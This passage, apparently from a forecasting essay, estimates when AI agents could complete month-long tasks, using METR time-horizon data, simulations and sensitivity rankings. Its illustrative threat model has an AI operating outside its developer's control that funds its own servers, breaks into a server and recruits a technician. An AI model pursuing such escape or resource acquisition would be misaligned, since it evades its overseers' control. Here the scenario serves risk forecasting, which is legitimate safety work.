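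METR now considers this intermediate stage relevant to risk. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.2 did not reach its threshold for accelerating AI research. Mowshowitz disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) because of METR's assessment.

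Measuring acceleration directly avoids guessing which horizon would be dangerous. It also covers everything that affects the pace of research, including work that METR's tasks leave out. But the measured acceleration comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that it may therefore overstate progress on messy work.

A direct measurement also describes the recent past, so forecasting when acceleration will reach a higher level still requires extrapolation. One doubling measured at one company is a much shorter record than the horizon trend. Outsiders can measure a model's task horizon once the model is public, but the acceleration estimate needed months of access that only Anthropic could grant. That estimate also cannot show how the original forecasts turned out inside OpenAI.

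A new six-month forecast could reasonably use both methods. METR could estimate the expected capability from the horizon trend, provided the task set extends well beyond the forecast limit, and use the developer's internal data to check whether research is already speeding up. METR would also need to state in advance what result would make it abandon the conclusion of low risk, such as a particular 80% horizon on messy research tasks or a particular speed-up of researchers.

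## A complete estimate with its uncertainties ranked

Suppose an AI system is running outside its developer's control and has to pay for its own servers. It plans to build an online service and sell it to companies. The scenario is invented, and all four of its inputs are illustrative:

- A skilled newcomer would need a work-month, or 167 hours, to do the work.
- The AI needs an 80% chance of success, because a visible failure would draw attention.
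- Its horizon on this work is a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks. Customers change their minds, selling is not software work, and no program can score the result.
- The first large customers take six months to sign and pay, however fast the AI works.

Agents start with a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. Each requirement raises the 50% horizon they would need on METR's tasks:

| Requirement | Multiplier | Doublings | 50% horizon needed on METR's tasks |
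|---|---|---|---|
| A work-month of labour | 4.2 | 2.1 | 167 hours |
| 80% success | 10 | 3.3 | 1,670 hours |
| Messiness and field | 10 | 3.3 | 16,700 hours |
| All three | About 420 | 8.7 | 16,700 hours |

The capability arrives after about 31 months, in mid-2029, if task horizons double every 3.6 months, and after about 61 months, in late 2031, if they double every seven months. Without the corrections, agents would need only 2.1 doublings and, at the faster rate, would reach it in mid-2027.

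The service would bring in its first large payments in December 2029 on the fast trend and June 2032 on the slow one, about six months after the capability date in each case. Almost all of that delay is the wait for customers, because an agent working at five times human speed would finish the 167 hours in a day and a half.

The two corrections account for 6.6 of the 8.7 doublings. An estimate for a month-long task therefore assumes that the trend continues until agents have a 50% chance of completing clean software tasks that take more than eight work-years, while the longest task in TH1.1 takes 30 hours.

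A forecaster can check the corrections against what agents do today. Dividing 40 hours by ten twice gives 24 minutes, so the example implies that current agents succeed 80% of the time on messy tasks of that length. By Naam's figures, the 80% horizon inside OpenAI is about 12 minutes, or roughly 40 minutes if some of the recorded tasks were impossible, and the example falls between the two.

The tenfold gap (3.3 doublings) between the 50% and 80% horizons is probably too large. A slope shared by all models gives 2.4 doublings, though Claude Opus 4.6's own curve matches the tenfold figure. Malo and colleagues report a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for the last model on the TH1.1 chart, a gap of 2.5 doublings. They also list GPT-6 Astra among the models released in September 2026. If the 40-hour horizon belongs to that model, counting from its release would move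 every date about two months earlier.

### Simulating the date

To turn the estimate into a range, the forecaster gives each input a low, a middle and a high value. The true value should have a one-in-ten chance of being below the low value and a one-in-ten chance of being above the high one. These ranges are illustrative too, but they follow the evidence for each step:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
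|---|---|---|---|
| Human working time | 42 hours | 167 hours | 668 hours |
| Current 50% horizon | 20 hours | 40 hours | 80 hours |
| Gap between 50% and 80% success | 1.6 doublings | 2.4 doublings | 3.4 doublings |
| Correction for messiness and field | 3 | 10 | 40 |
| Doubling time | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| Waiting time | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

The range for human working time assumes an expert estimate with the fourfold spread that METR found. The range for the current horizon is guided by METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1, which was 320 minutes with a 95% interval of 170 to 729, about a factor of two each way. Technical choices add smaller errors. On the same tasks, METR measured 122 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with one testing system and 164 with another. When METR corrected its calculation error in March 2026, recent 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.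 A 20% fall is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of growth.

The doubling time could rise further than it could fall. *METR Time Horizons* argues that horizons were growing about tenfold a year after 2024, up from threefold before, and that growth will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. By then, reinforcement learning will take up a sizable share of spending on computing power, so companies won't be able to expand it as quickly. Threefold annual growth means a doubling time of 7.6 months, slightly above the high value in the table.

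The simulation works on logarithms, so that halving and doubling an input count as equal steps. A spreadsheet can run it:

1. For each input, draw a random number *z* from a standard normal distribution, the usual bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Turn *z* into a value for the input, using the logarithms of the low, middle and high values *l*, *m* and *u* (the success gap is already in doublings, so it needs no logarithm):

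$$x = \begin{cases} m + z\,(m-l)/1.28 & \text{if } z<0 \\ m + z\,(u-m)/1.28 & \text{if } z\ge 0 \end{cases}$$

3. Work out the number of doublings from the sampled working time, current horizon, success gap and correction. If the total is negative, agents already have the capability, so set it to zero.
4. Multiply by the sampled doubling time to get the capability date. Add the sampled waiting time to get the completion date.
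5. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the dates. The 1,000th, 5,000th and 9,000th are the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile.

The middle row of the results adds one more input, which lets each doubling take between 10% less and 10% more time than the one before:

| Result | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, constant doubling time | May 2028 | August 2029 | November 2031 |
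| Capability, changing doubling time | April 2028 | July 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| Completion, constant doubling time | December 2028 | March 2030 | June 2032 |

With a constant doubling time, the capability arrives before 2029 in about 28% of the samples and before 2031 in about 82%. The median is close to the single estimate of mid-2029 partly by luck, because the smaller success gap brings the date forward and the longer middle doubling time pushes it back by almost as much.

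The simulation almost rules out a sharp acceleration, because fewer than one sample in 500 has a doubling time under two months. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is a reason to give sharp acceleration more weight. Mowshowitz calculates that naively extrapolating that finding puts self-improving AI systems less than a year away. If a fifth of the samples used a doubling time of two months, the median and the 10th percentile would each move four months earlier, to April 2029 and January 2028.

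Malo and colleagues published the closest existing calculation, also with 10,000 samples. They repeatedly changed which models went into the fit and recorded when each fitted line reached a given task length. Using models since 2023, they estimated that agents will complete work-month tasks at 50% success around September 2027, with a 5th to 95th percentile range from April 2027 to February 2028.

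That range is only ten months wide because it covers one source of error, the choice of models. It leaves out errors in METR's tasks and any change in the pace of progress. Their own test shows how much a change of pace can matter. They fitted a trend to models released before coding agents arrived in February 2025, and all eight later frontier models beat it, typically by a factor of 3.6. At their doubling time of 129 days, an error of that size moves a date by about eight months.

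At 80% success, the estimated dates for a work-month task run from September 2028 to August 2030, depending on which years of data the trend is fitted to. These dates do not include a correction for messiness. A tenfold correction would add 14 months at a 129-day doubling time and move the earlier date to November 2029, three months after the simulated median. Both calculations use METR's data, so their agreement mainly confirms the arithmetic.

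### Which inputs matter most

To rank the inputs, the forecaster moves one at a time from its low to its high value and leaves the rest at their middle values. The table gives the difference in months, for the work-month and for a work-year with the same corrections:

| Input | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 31 | 45 |
| Whether doublings get shorter or longer | 22 | 50 |
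| Human working time | 16 | 16 |
| Correction for messiness and field | 15 | 15 |
| Waiting time (completion date only) | 9 | 9 |
| Current horizon | 8 | 8 |
| Success gap | 7 | 7 |

The doubling time ranks first for the work-month task because it multiplies everything else. The bottom five inputs each shift the date by a fixed number of months, whatever the task length. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the same point about its 80% horizons. They are ten times lower, but using them moves its dates by no more than about a year because the change is "just a level-shift".

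For the work-year, the shape of the trend becomes the largest source of uncertainty. Agents reach the work-year in March 2029 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and in May 2033 if each takes 10% more. Without corrections, the same choice changes the date for a work-month by less than a month, because agents are only two doublings away. With the corrections, they are almost eight doublings away, so even a forecast for a fairly short task depends on how the trend behaves years from now. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of human time are not always equal steps in difficulty for AI, so forecasters have no strong reason to assume a constant doubling time over that many doublings.

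A work-year is also harder to estimate than a work-month. If an expert's estimate for the longer task could be wrong by a factor of ten instead of four, human working time would account for 27 months of the uncertainty instead of 16, but would still rank third.

The ranking also shows where more research would help. Timing four newcomers on a close substitute for the work-month would cut the uncertainty due to human working time from 16 months to about six. Measuring today's horizon more precisely could remove at most eight months of uncertainty. Narrowing the top two inputs would take repeated measurements of the same kind of work over a year or more.

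### Scenarios that need several tasks

Suppose the scenario also requires the AI to break into a server and recruit a technician. It can't happen until the AI can do all three tasks, so the forecaster should find the latest of the three dates in each sample, then take the median of those latest dates.

Taking the median date for each task and then the latest of those medians gives too early an answer, because in many samples at least one task arrives late and delays the scenario. Suppose all three tasks have the same range of dates as the work-month above, so that each median, and therefore the latest, is August 2029. If the three dates were independent, the chance that all three capabilities had arrived would reach 50% only when each had a 79% chance, since 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is about one half. That happens in November 2030, 15 months after the latest median.

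The same models drive progress on all three tasks, so a better simulation draws one doubling time per sample, uses it for every task, and draws the other inputs separately for each task. The latest of the three dates then has a median of April 2030, eight months after the latest of the tasks' individual medians. The gap would shrink further if the tasks also shared other inputs, such as the messiness correction.

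### Errors to check for

The effects in this table assume the middle doubling time of four months:

| Error | Effect on the example | How to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting unreliability twice | About 10 months too late | The corrections imply that agents can do less today than they already do |
| Using an insider's hours as a newcomer's | About 5 months too early | The person who gave the estimate already knows the system |
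| Treating the corrections as independent | A range up to half as wide as it should be | Several corrections come from the same data or the same person |
| Adding up tasks that run in parallel | 6 months too late for three work-months | The required horizon is longer than any piece one worker has to carry |
| Quoting one date | Hides a range of three and a half years | The forecast names a month but no probability |

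A forecaster counts unreliability twice by correcting for a higher success rate when the messiness correction already includes it. Naam's 33-fold ratio compares 80% horizons with 80% horizons, so a forecaster who uses it still has to correct for the gap between 50% and 80% horizons. The 200-fold ratio between METR's 50% horizon and OpenAI's internal 80% horizon already includes that gap. Correcting for it again would imply an 80% horizon of about two and a half minutes inside OpenAI, a fifth of the measured one.

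Insider hours are harder to spot because experts seldom say whose speed they have in mind. The forecaster can ask them how long a task that METR has timed would take, such as the script for converting data between formats, which took newcomers 56 minutes. If they say about 20 minutes, the forecaster should multiply their other estimates by nearly three. The multiplier should be smaller for long tasks if part of the difference is a fixed time for settling in.

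The simulation treats the errors in working time, current horizon, success gap and messiness as independent, so they partly cancel out and combine to about three doublings in either direction, or 12 months. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the total would be almost six doublings, or 23 months.

Some of these errors are probably correlated. An expert who forgets the awkward parts of a project will underestimate both its length and its messiness. Messiness and the doubling time may also be linked, since a large gap between clean and messy work could result from agents improving more slowly on messy work. The forecaster can test the effect of such correlations by using the same *z* for every input that might share a cause. If the range barely changes, assuming independence has little effect on the estimate.

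Forecasters who add up parallel tasks have usually started from a project's total budget. If three workers could each build one part of the service in a work-month, the required horizon is 167 hours, not 501 hours, plus whatever planning and assembly one worker has to do.

Readers also can't fairly judge a forecast afterwards if it gives only a single date. Cotra published a range for the end of 2026 as well as a median, so readers could see that November's 40 hours had reached the top of that range.

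Agents also become capable gradually. If success falls with task length as it does on METR's tasks, and agents reach an 80% chance of completing a work-month task in August 2029, they would already have about a 40% chance in August 2028. An AI that could fail unnoticed and try again might therefore succeed before August 2029.

The agent might also get help from people when it is stuck, but that may save less time than the longer horizon suggests. METR notes that an agent needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention takes more work.
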